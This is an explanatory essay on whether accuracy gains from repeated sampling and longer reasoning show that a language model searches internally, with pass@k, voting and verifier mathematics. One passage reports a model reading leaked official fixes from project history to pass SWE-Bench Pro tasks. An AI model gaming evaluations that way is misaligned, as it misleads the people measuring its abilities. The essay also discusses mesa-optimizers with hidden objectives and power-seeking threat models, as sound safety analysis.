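# What gains from parallel sampling and from longer reasoning show about search inside a language model

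## The question, and what counts as search inside a model

Test-time compute is the computing a language model uses while it answers a question, rather than during training. Using more of it usually improves the answers, and there are two basic ways to do so. A user can put the same question to the model many times and keep one of the answers, or can let the model reason for longer before it answers once. Some people in AI safety take such gains as a sign that the model itself searches through options, which would make it less like a tool and more like an agent.

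GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from Z.ai, shows both gains. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had it attempt 100 command-line tasks 32 times each, starting every attempt in a fresh copy of the environment. Single attempts succeeded 72.8% of the time, and at least one of the 32 attempts succeeded on 92.0% of the tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition, and varied the setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Accuracy per attempt was 46.0% with reasoning switched off and 90.7% at the maximum setting.

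The network's weights stayed the same in both experiments. The first result shows that GLM-5.2 can solve many tasks that it does not solve reliably. The second shows that it does something useful when given room for longer reasoning. Neither percentage shows whether it weighs alternatives against each other as it reasons.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model runs once to produce each token, and each run is called a forward pass. In a forward pass, the model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer sends numbers called hidden activations to the next, and these numbers never appear in the text.

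A program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and starts the next forward pass, so the same question can get different answers. If the model puts 70% on "12" and 20% on "14" after "the answer is", ten draws will give roughly seven 12s and two 14s. The differences compound over a long answer, because an attempt that happens to open with algebra continues differently from one that opens with a diagram.

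*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, information moves only upward through the layers during a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, this puts a hard limit on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, for any single token. A model can get around the limit by writing, since each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. Current models learn to write long chains through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards chains ending in good answers. The model before that stage is the base model.

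Sequential reasoning means using more computation on a single attempt, in which each step can use the earlier ones. Most services offer a setting for it, and researchers can also force it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method in which the software blocks the marker that would end the model's thinking and appends the word "Wait". The gain depends heavily on the task. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), moving from low to high reasoning raises the larger model's score from 50.4% to 92.5% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 85.9% to 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

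Parallel sampling means generating several attempts at one problem independently. The program that requests the attempts, scores or counts them and returns one is the sampling loop. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. GLM-5.2's 92.0% is a coverage figure with k equal to 32. To return a correct answer, the loop must still select a correct attempt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, list the usual ways to select one: take the most common final answer, run candidate programs on tests, or have a model judge the candidates. The first is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The other two use a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt, such as a test suite, a model acting as judge or a proof checker. Returning the attempt that a verifier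 scores highest is called best-of-n. Verifiers make mistakes, and a verifier's false positive rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong attempt. In the command-line experiment, successes were identified by the benchmark's own grader, which most users don't have.

Experiments often mix parallel and sequential compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit answers repeatedly within one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, resubmitting added 9.3 percentage points when the software only acknowledged each answer and 25.2 when it indicated whether the answer was right. The submissions were sequential, but much of the larger gain depended on feedback from an outside verifier, which showed the model when to try something else. Part of even the 9.3-point gain came from repeated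 guessing, since the researchers credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct.

### What counts as search

Search means generating alternatives, evaluating them against a criterion, and selecting among them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition that shaped the safety debate. It calls a system an optimizer if the system looks through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't compare options, although its designer did. Most image classifiers are not optimizers either. The training algorithm searched through possible weights for ones that classify well, but the finished network classifies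 images without searching.

Training could also produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behavior in those mazes would not show which.

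They also give a reason to expect such networks, in the form of a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possible policies. Training has *P* bits to spend and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f(x)* bits, and training spreads the remainder over all the situations. Each situation then receives

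$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose *P* = 1,000 and building a search that adds 20 bits at run time uses 500 of that. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits for each and a network with search gets 70. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 20.5. Greater diversity of situations therefore favours search in this model, though the model's inventors call its assumptions questionable.

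Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on which algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behaviour. Benchmark scores, and curves of those scores against the amount of computing used, describe only input-output behaviour. Such a curve can make internal search more or less credible, but it cannot show directly that search occurs.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it, and try another, and only the final choice counts. Simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm, works like this. A control process gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes, as a heat-seeking missile does. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside. Demski regards this combination as clearly "agent-like",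 but suspects that systems become agent-like somewhat before that point. If that is right, showing that a model does not search would not show that it is harmless, since a guided missile may also work entirely by formula.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of optimizer by when they do the work of solving a problem. A direct optimizer works out a response to each particular problem, as a chess engine does when it grows a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions from many solved examples, then applies it to new problems with little compute. A direct optimizer can use more compute to search deeper, with no obvious stopping point, while an amortised one can only approximate more closely the solutions its training data made likely. This difference is a reasonable basis for reading gains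 from extra compute as a sign of search. Millidge thought a single forward pass was poorly suited to powerful search, but already saw in chain-of-thought prompting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

The concept of search has no sharp boundary. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game by playing out many possible continuations, clearly counts. Human experts are a harder case. NicholasKees and janus note that people rarely enumerate complete solutions; a chess player may instead search among constraints, looking for threats that any good plan must deal with. A researcher who inspects a network for lists of candidate moves could miss that kind of search. At the other extreme, a schoolchild can solve two linear equations by elimination without considering any alternatives. If that counted as search, so would every successful computation, and the question of whether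 a model searches would be trivial.

### Three places where a search could run

Suppose a program asks a model for 50 versions of a sorting function, runs each against a set of unit tests, and returns the first that passes. The sampling loop contains all three parts of a search, but the model writes the functions without comparing them.

A model asked for two whole numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 60 might write that 7 and 10 give 70, that 6 and 11 give 66, and that 5 and 12 give 60, then stop. This search happens in the written reasoning. If the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, anyone can read which pairs the model tried and how it tested them.

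The last place search could happen is in the hidden activations. Suppose a chess network must output a move immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Its middle layers might represent several candidate moves and the likely replies, and its upper layers might compare them and output only the best one. Another network might output the same move by recognising the pattern on the board, and the two would look identical from outside. NicholasKees and janus give reasons to doubt that transformers do much of this internal search. Explicit enumeration takes a lot of computation, the number of layers is fixed, and because layers do not share weights, a subroutine that the search needs five times has to be learned five times. They call the alternative a "giant bag of heuristics", and they think only examining a network's internals can settle which hypothesis is right.

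Internal search is search that the model carries out itself, in its chain of thought or in its activations. It is usually easy to distinguish from search by a sampling loop, but some cases are harder to classify. When a loop uses the model to judge 50 functions the model wrote, the model does the evaluation and the program does the rest of the search, so the system as a whole searches even though no single attempt contains the search.

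Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, built two of the three arrangements using transformers trained on textual records of board games. In the external version, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to track positions and value moves. This version reached grandmaster level at chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. For the internal version, they trained the model on search trees written out as text, so that it lists moves, follows them up, carries the values back and chooses a move, all in one continuous answer. In one chess position, the model found the only winning move when it used a tree, but preferred a different move when it didn't. Play improved with a larger search budget in both versions, so you could not tell from a plot of playing strength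 against computation alone which version had produced it.

### Why safety arguments care about the location

People have long hoped that advanced AI could remain a tool. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report Eric Drexler's argument that collections of specialised AI tools could reach superhuman ability without including a planner that pursues goals. They also report the objections that competition may push developers towards agents anyway, and that a system made of tools might behave as an agent even if none of its parts does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) examines the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and finds it strongest when it assumes something like "agentic planning". Both positions make it important whether a system generates plans and chooses among them based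 on their expected outcomes, though neither equates search with agency.

Some proposals for safer AI depend on whether the model itself runs a search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It argues that dangerous agency requires affordances (means of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence together, and its design leaves out the goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) allows the overall system to look things up and gather information, but puts whatever agency this takes into explicit, audited code around a non-agentic predictor. People can read the criterion used by a search in that outer code, limit its attempts and switch it off. If the predictor ran its own search, with a criterion hidden in learned weights, that would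 defeat much of the design's purpose.

Researchers therefore need an outward sign of internal search, and the obvious candidate is how a model responds to extra computing. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) listed three properties to expect of a planning agent, one of which is that it makes good use of additional thinking time. They trained a network with no built-in planner on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and it solved considerably more puzzles when made to wait for some extra steps before its first move. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same effect in their own agent. They describe the improvement as planning-like behaviour because an agent able to plan could use the added time to refine its plan. They did not rely on this evidence alone and also examined the network's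 activations, which raises a further distinction between holding a plan and having searched for one.

### When a gain is evidence

As a deduction, the step from "planners benefit from more time" to "this system benefits, so it plans" is invalid. It can still be good evidence. How good depends on how often systems that do not search benefit too. A gain is evidence for internal search only so far as it is more probable if the model searches than if it does not. In symbols, with *S* for "the model searches internally" and *G* for the observed gain,

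$$\frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(\text{not } S \mid G)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(G \mid \text{not } S)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Say someone is 30% confident that a model searches when it reasons at length, and then learns that its accuracy rises with longer reasoning. Suppose the chance of such a rise is 90% if the model searches and 60% if it does not. The ratio is then 1.5, so the odds move from 3 to 7 up to 4.5 to 7, and confidence rises from 30% to about 39%. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, a high chance of the rise if the model searches is not enough to make the rise strong evidence of search. Most of the argument is about how likely the rise would be if the model did not search.

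There are good reasons to put that second figure high. Long multiplication takes many steps and involves no alternatives, so a model that only carries out such procedures in writing will also do better when it can write more. A model may also use the extra effort to look up the answer. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, on 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. Its success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at the highest effort tested. But the project files still contained the official fixes in their history, and the model read the relevant fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings. Most of the apparent gain from longer reasoning therefore seems to have come from looking up the answer. However,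 44 tasks is a small sample, and even with these restrictions, low-effort reasoning did better than no reasoning, which scored 43.2%.

More detailed patterns can be better evidence of search than a rise in performance alone. The UK's AI Security Institute finds in *More compute, more capability* that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. We would expect this pattern from search, which needs an evaluation step, but also from plain trial and error in which the computer, not the model, does the checking.

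For parallel sampling, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Each attempt is made independently, so one can't improve another, and coverage will rise for any system that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same problem. In the same way, a die is far more likely to show a six in 32 rolls than in one. On the command-line tasks where GLM-5.2 gained 19.2 points from 32 attempts, Suvarna and colleagues measured a gain of 43.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller and weaker model. GLM-5.2 had less room to improve, which accounts for some of the difference. But if the size of the gain measured internal search, the weaker model would be doing more of it.

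## Why repeated sampling solves more problems

The gain in coverage from extra independent attempts depends only on the success rate on each problem and the number of attempts, so we can infer little from it about what happens inside an attempt.

### From one problem to a benchmark

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

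$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once, 100 give 63.4% and 500 give 99.3%. Each attempt multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, so that chance falls exponentially and approaches zero for any success rate above zero.

Coverage on a benchmark of *M* problems is the average of these chances, where problem *i* has its own success rate:

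$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right].$$

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting the model's average accuracy into the first formula, instead of computing the sum, overestimates coverage whenever success rates differ across problems. Extra attempts help little on problems the model nearly always or almost never solves, but this shortcut treats every problem as if it had the average success rate.

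In practice nobody knows the success rates, so researchers make *n* attempts at each problem and count the *c* correct ones. Simply using *c*/*n* for *p* gives a biased estimate. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced for code generation in 2021, instead considers every possible set of *k* attempts out of the *n* and works out what share of those sets contains a correct one:

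$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose one of ten attempts was correct and we want to estimate coverage at five attempts. Half of all sets of five contain the correct attempt, so the standard estimator gives 50%. The simpler method gives 41%, because it in effect draws with replacement and can pick the same failed attempt twice. The standard estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would approach the true value, but it only works for *k* up to *n*.

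### What the measurements found

Most later work builds on a measurement by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics word problems. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt ended in the right answer, whether or not a user could have picked it out. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weights model from Meta, coverage (the share of problems solved) was 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) at 10,000.

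Some very weak models gained even more. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems per attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% with the same increase in attempts. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, so repeated sampling does not always help at a practical budget.

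Recent models behave the same way. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, sampled 2,048 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weights model from Alibaba, went from 69.64% on a single attempt to 96.67% coverage, or 29 problems. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B went from 12.22% to 73.33%, or 22 problems. Song and Zheng cut off every attempt at 8,192 tokens. When they doubled that limit for the larger model, single-attempt accuracy rose to 75.86%, but coverage stayed at 29 problems.

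### Why the averaged curve is a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often fell roughly as a power law, *ak*^(−*b*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are fitted to each model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, that logarithm is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so each doubling of the attempts divides the unsolved share by about the same factor. This is far slower than exponential decay.

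This looks odd, because failure on each problem falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) replotted the Pythia results on the 128 MATH problems one problem at a time. Each problem followed an exponential, but the average over problems followed a power law, with an exponent *b* ranging from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest.

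Repeated sampling keeps solving more problems because the hardest ones take many attempts. After *k* attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with a success rate well above 1/*k* and has probably not solved those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with success rates under 1/*k*. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) gives the value of one more attempt after *k* failures as *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the problem's success rate. This value is largest when *p* is 1/(*k* + 1). The first few attempts therefore solve the easy problems, and the thousandth mostly helps with problems that the model solves about once in a thousand tries. How fast coverage grows at that stage depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

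A Beta distribution makes this precise. It is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to *p*^(*α*−1)(1 − *p*)^(*β*−1). The smaller *α* is, the more problems pile up near a success rate of zero. To get the expected unsolved share, average (1 − *p*)^*k* over this density. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − *p*) by *k*, so the integral is again a Beta function, B, and we can write it with the gamma function, Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions:

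$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponentials have averaged to a power law with exponent *α*.

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 4.5, the average success rate is 10%. The unsolved share is 20.2% after 100 attempts and 2.1% after 10,000, so making 100 times as many attempts cuts it about tenfold. About 23% of problems have success rates below 1 in 100 and 2.3% have rates below 1 in 10,000, which is close to the unsolved shares, as the rough argument implies. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many attempts, which is four times as many here. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 10%, the unsolved share would halve every 6.6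 attempts instead of following a power law.

The Llama figures also fit an exponent of about one half. The unsolved share fell elevenfold over the same hundredfold range, from 17.1% to 1.56%, although the 1.56% represents only two problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates near zero behaves like *p*^(*b*−1), the curve is eventually a power law with exponent *b*. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. They conjecture that benchmarks have this property partly because their designers want a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to take an interest in a curve that looks like a law. Whatever the reason, the power law comes from how difficulty is distributed across a set of problems for a particular model, and is not evidence of a process inside the model that improves steadily with scale.

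Extrapolating these curves is also riskier than their smoothness suggests. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that pooled counts from *n* attempts per problem determine nothing about the distribution of *p* except the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on through *p*^*n*. Beyond *n* attempts, distributions that fit the counts equally well usually predict different coverage. For four cases from the data of Brown and colleagues, Singh and Singh calculated what 16 attempts per problem would imply about the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with an unlimited number of problems, the highest possible share was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst.

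### A guesser and two models with the same accuracy

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, so its coverage at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. At 2,048 attempts its coverage is 87%, or about 26 problems out of 30. Qwen3.5-2B solved 22 with the same number of attempts, even though it is over 100 times as accurate on a single attempt. So a random number generator can beat a language model on coverage without weighing up any alternatives.

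Suppose two models both have a single-attempt accuracy of 10%. One has a 10% success rate on every problem. The other always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. The table shows their coverage, along with that of the Beta example and the guesser.

| Success rates | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
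| Beta distribution with a mean of 10% | 10% | 45.3% | 79.8% | 93.5% | 97.9% |
| 100% on a tenth of problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% on every problem (the guesser) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

The top row has the largest gain, but a program that does no search could produce it by storing the answer to every problem and printing it one time in ten. The flat third row could come from a lookup table containing a tenth of the answers, or from a system that searches carefully and always succeeds on geometry but can do nothing else. The steepness of the curve therefore doesn't show whether a system searches internally.

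Bae makes the general point in passing. An attempt in the coverage formula can be a single sample, a chain of self-correction, a long reasoning trace or a whole tree search, as long as repeated runs are independent and succeed equally often. Replace a model that searches with one that doesn't, keep its success rate on each problem the same, and the expected curve will not move. In terms of the likelihood ratio, with *S* as before, write *R* for the success rates on all the problems and *C* for the coverage curve. Then

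$$\frac{P(C \mid R, S)}{P(C \mid R, \text{not } S)} = 1.$$

The success rates themselves can still be evidence. If a model solves a new and difficult problem on 70% of its attempts, internal search is one possible explanation. But this evidence comes from how good the individual attempts are, and the coverage curve adds nothing to it. The curve contains less information than the rates. Song and Zheng point out that if two problems with success rates of 80% and 20% swap rates, coverage stays the same at every number of attempts, although the model now fails more often on a different problem.

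All this depends on the attempts being independent. If they share a source of error that changes from one batch to the next, such as a misleading retrieved document, they tend to fail together. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that coverage then falls below what the formula gives for the average success rate. Coverage can also exceed the formula if attempts don't repeat earlier ones. For example, a guesser choosing among 1,000 numbers has a 63% chance of finding the answer within 1,000 attempts if it has no memory, but is certain to find it if it never repeats a number. Coverage above the formula would therefore show that later attempts were using information about earlier ones. The attempts would then no longer be parallel samples, and the memory might well be in the sampling loop rather than the model.

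### What coverage shows about a model's reach

One could still argue that the coverage curve shows which solutions a model can produce at all, and researchers often read it this way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), for example, treats a drop in coverage at 256 attempts after further training as a shrinking of the model's "reachable set".

Song and Zheng removed 80% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only a few of these parallel sub-networks for each token. The damaged model still solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems within 2,048 attempts, against 29 for the original, but it needed 1,319 attempts per problem to reach a level of coverage that the original reached in 20. Coverage can help distinguish a model that has lost the ability to solve certain problems from one that now solves them rarely, which single-attempt accuracy alone cannot do. This makes it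 useful for judging what a model could do for a user willing to make many attempts.

A model's reach is meaningful only for a given number of samples. Brown and colleagues note that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will solve every problem. Reach also depends on the sampling settings, because software often discards unlikely tokens before each draw. Song and Zheng kept at most the 20 most likely tokens, which rules out some answers the network might otherwise have produced.

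Failures are also hard to interpret. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% will go unsolved in 2,048 attempts about 13% of the time, so an unsolved problem may still be one the model can occasionally solve. Solving more problems through repeated sampling also doesn't necessarily make a model better. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, Song and Zheng found that Qwen3.5-2B was less accurate per attempt than Qwen3.5-4B (42.31% against 55.45%) but solved more of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts (90.07% against 83.82%). Differences in grading between some of the Minerva runs may explain part of the gap. The weaker model may also give more varied answers, and so find correct answers to more problems.

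Measured coverage can include lucky guesses. In one AIME run with a less heavily pruned model, Song and Zheng found a problem for which only one of 2,048 attempts gave the correct answer, 393. The derivation in that attempt was wrong. It dropped the same term in two places, and the errors cancelled because one added 243 and the other subtracted 243. That one attempt raised measured coverage by 3.33 percentage points.

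Most correct answers in an experiment by Brown and colleagues did not come from this kind of luck. They read 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the official answer to a grade-school math problem from the GSM8K benchmark. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them and invalid in six, and the other three concerned a problem whose official answer was wrong. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 chains were valid and only one was invalid.

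However, this is only mildly reassuring about very large numbers of attempts. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer on a fraction *r* of attempts and guesses it by luck on a fraction *g*. Luck then accounts for *g*/(*g* + *r*) of its correct answers. If *g* is 0.1%, as for the AIME guesser, that share is 1% when *r* is 10%, 50% when *r* is 0.1%, and 91% when *r* is 0.01%. Luck therefore matters most on problems that the model hardly ever solves, and the gains from very large numbers of attempts come from these problems. Most of the chains that Brown and colleagues read came from problems with much higher success rates.

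Real models don't guess uniformly, so the luck rate for a particular problem could be well above or below 0.1%. Qwen3.5-2B solved fewer AIME problems than expected from uniform guessing, which suggests that on several problems it either kept returning the same wrong answers or ran out of tokens before answering. Still, the number of possible answers is a reasonable guide to how far to trust coverage. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing reaches 94% coverage in ten attempts, so high coverage there is almost no evidence of ability. On AIME, one success in a thousand attempts is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. Random typing, however, would practically never produce a long proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A single success in 10,000 attempts therefore shows that the model can write that proof, whether by recalling a similar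 one, following a standard method or trying out alternatives along the way.

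## How voting and verifiers limit what sampling can deliver

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled attempt is correct. A vote or a verifier then has to select a correct attempt, and the accuracy of either method usually stops improving well below coverage as samples are added.

### Majority voting returns the most common answer

As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer on a single attempt, so the winner is almost certain to be the model's most likely answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves that the accuracy of voting on any one problem therefore approaches 100% if the most likely answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Over a benchmark, it proves that accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is right. This share is called the modal ceiling, and extra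 attempts cannot raise it.

Voting can succeed on one question and fail on another even when a model answers both correctly on 30% of attempts. If the wrong answers to the first question are split evenly among ten alternatives, at 7% each, the right answer is the most common, and a vote among 100 attempts selects it more than 99.9% of the time. If 45% of attempts at the second question give the same wrong answer and the other 25% are spread over many others, a vote among 100 attempts is right only about 4% of the time, far less often than a single attempt. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is the same for both questions, at 97% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 100.

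Both kinds of question appear in real data. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyses 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. On 43% of the problems, then, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote returned a wrong one.

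The same data show how much voting gains when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If the right answer needed more than half of the votes, rather than just more than any other answer, the ceiling would be 20% instead of 45%. So more than half of the problems that voting got right were like the first question above, where the model is usually wrong but rarely repeats the same wrong answer.

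Larger models have the same gap between coverage and voting accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on 128 MATH problems, but voting on those attempts stayed near 43% accuracy. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same model got 77% right per attempt and 87% by voting, while coverage was nearly 100%.

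Programs need a different kind of vote, because two correct programs seldom match word for word. One method runs all the candidates on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and returns a program from the largest group. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. It did best when the correct group was the largest, did much worse when that group was the second largest, and could not find the correct solution when that group ranked third or lower.

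### Why more votes can lower accuracy

On a single question, voting over more samples moves accuracy steadily towards 100% or zero. Average accuracy over many questions can rise and then fall, because easy questions finish improving before hard ones finish getting worse. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works this out exactly for questions with two possible answers.

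Let *q* be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Two extra votes can change the result only if the vote so far was as close as an odd number allows. Going from 2*n* + 1 votes to 2*n* + 3 therefore changes the accuracy on that question by

$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{\,n+1}\,(2q-1).$$

The last factor determines whether accuracy rises or falls. It rises when *q* is above one half and falls when *q* is below. The power of *q*(1 − *q*) determines how long accuracy keeps changing. This product is largest at one half, so accuracy keeps changing longest on questions where the model is close to undecided.

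In one of Liu's example populations, the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on three fifths of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Accuracy is 60.0% with one vote, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five. It falls to 62.8% with nine votes and approaches 60% as more are added, because the model is more likely to be right than wrong on only 60% of the questions. If *q* is the chance of a correct answer, *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.16 for the easier questions and 0.21 for the harder ones, so extra votes soon stop adding much accuracy on the easier questions while they continue to reduce it on the harder ones.

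Liu notes that Lingjiao Chen and colleagues observed such a reversal in 2024, when GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as they added votes. Liu also proves that a test with *J* attempts per question determines the accuracy of voting with up to *J* votes but not, in general, with more, so small experiments may not reveal a coming reversal.

*When More Sampling Hurts* predicts that making a model's answers more varied will raise the voting ceiling, but leaves testing this to later work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found that varied prompts improved coverage but not majority-vote results. When they added varied problem-solving instructions to the prompts for a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o-mini's coverage at 100 attempts rose from 82.1% to 89.9%. The lack of improvement under voting makes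 sense if the variety mostly adds correct answers that remain rare, since a vote discards rare answers even when a verifier can pick them out.

### The false-positive ceiling

A verifier checks each attempt separately, so it can select a correct answer even if few attempts reach it. But if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong attempts, those accumulate along with the correct ones as sampling continues.

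Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct. The verifier accepts correct attempts with probability *t*, its true positive rate, and wrong ones with probability *f*, its false positive rate. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. It is wrong and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The total chance of acceptance is

$$s = a + f(1-p).$$

After *N* independent attempts, the verifier has accepted at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Any accepted attempt is correct with probability *a*/*s*, and picking at random among the accepted ones does not change that. If returning nothing counts as a failure, the chance of returning a correct answer is

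$$\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

Iyengar derives this formula as a special case of one that covers several models at once. As *N* grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches a ceiling of *a*/*s*. This ratio is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

The table shows success on a problem that the model solves on 5% of attempts, with a verifier that accepts every correct attempt.

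| Attempts | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 80.1% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 83.9% | 51.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 84.0% | 51.3% |

A verifier that rejects 95% of wrong attempts sounds good, but here it leaves the user with little better than a coin toss. Wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, so even a small fraction of them is a large number. In odds, the ceiling is

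$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

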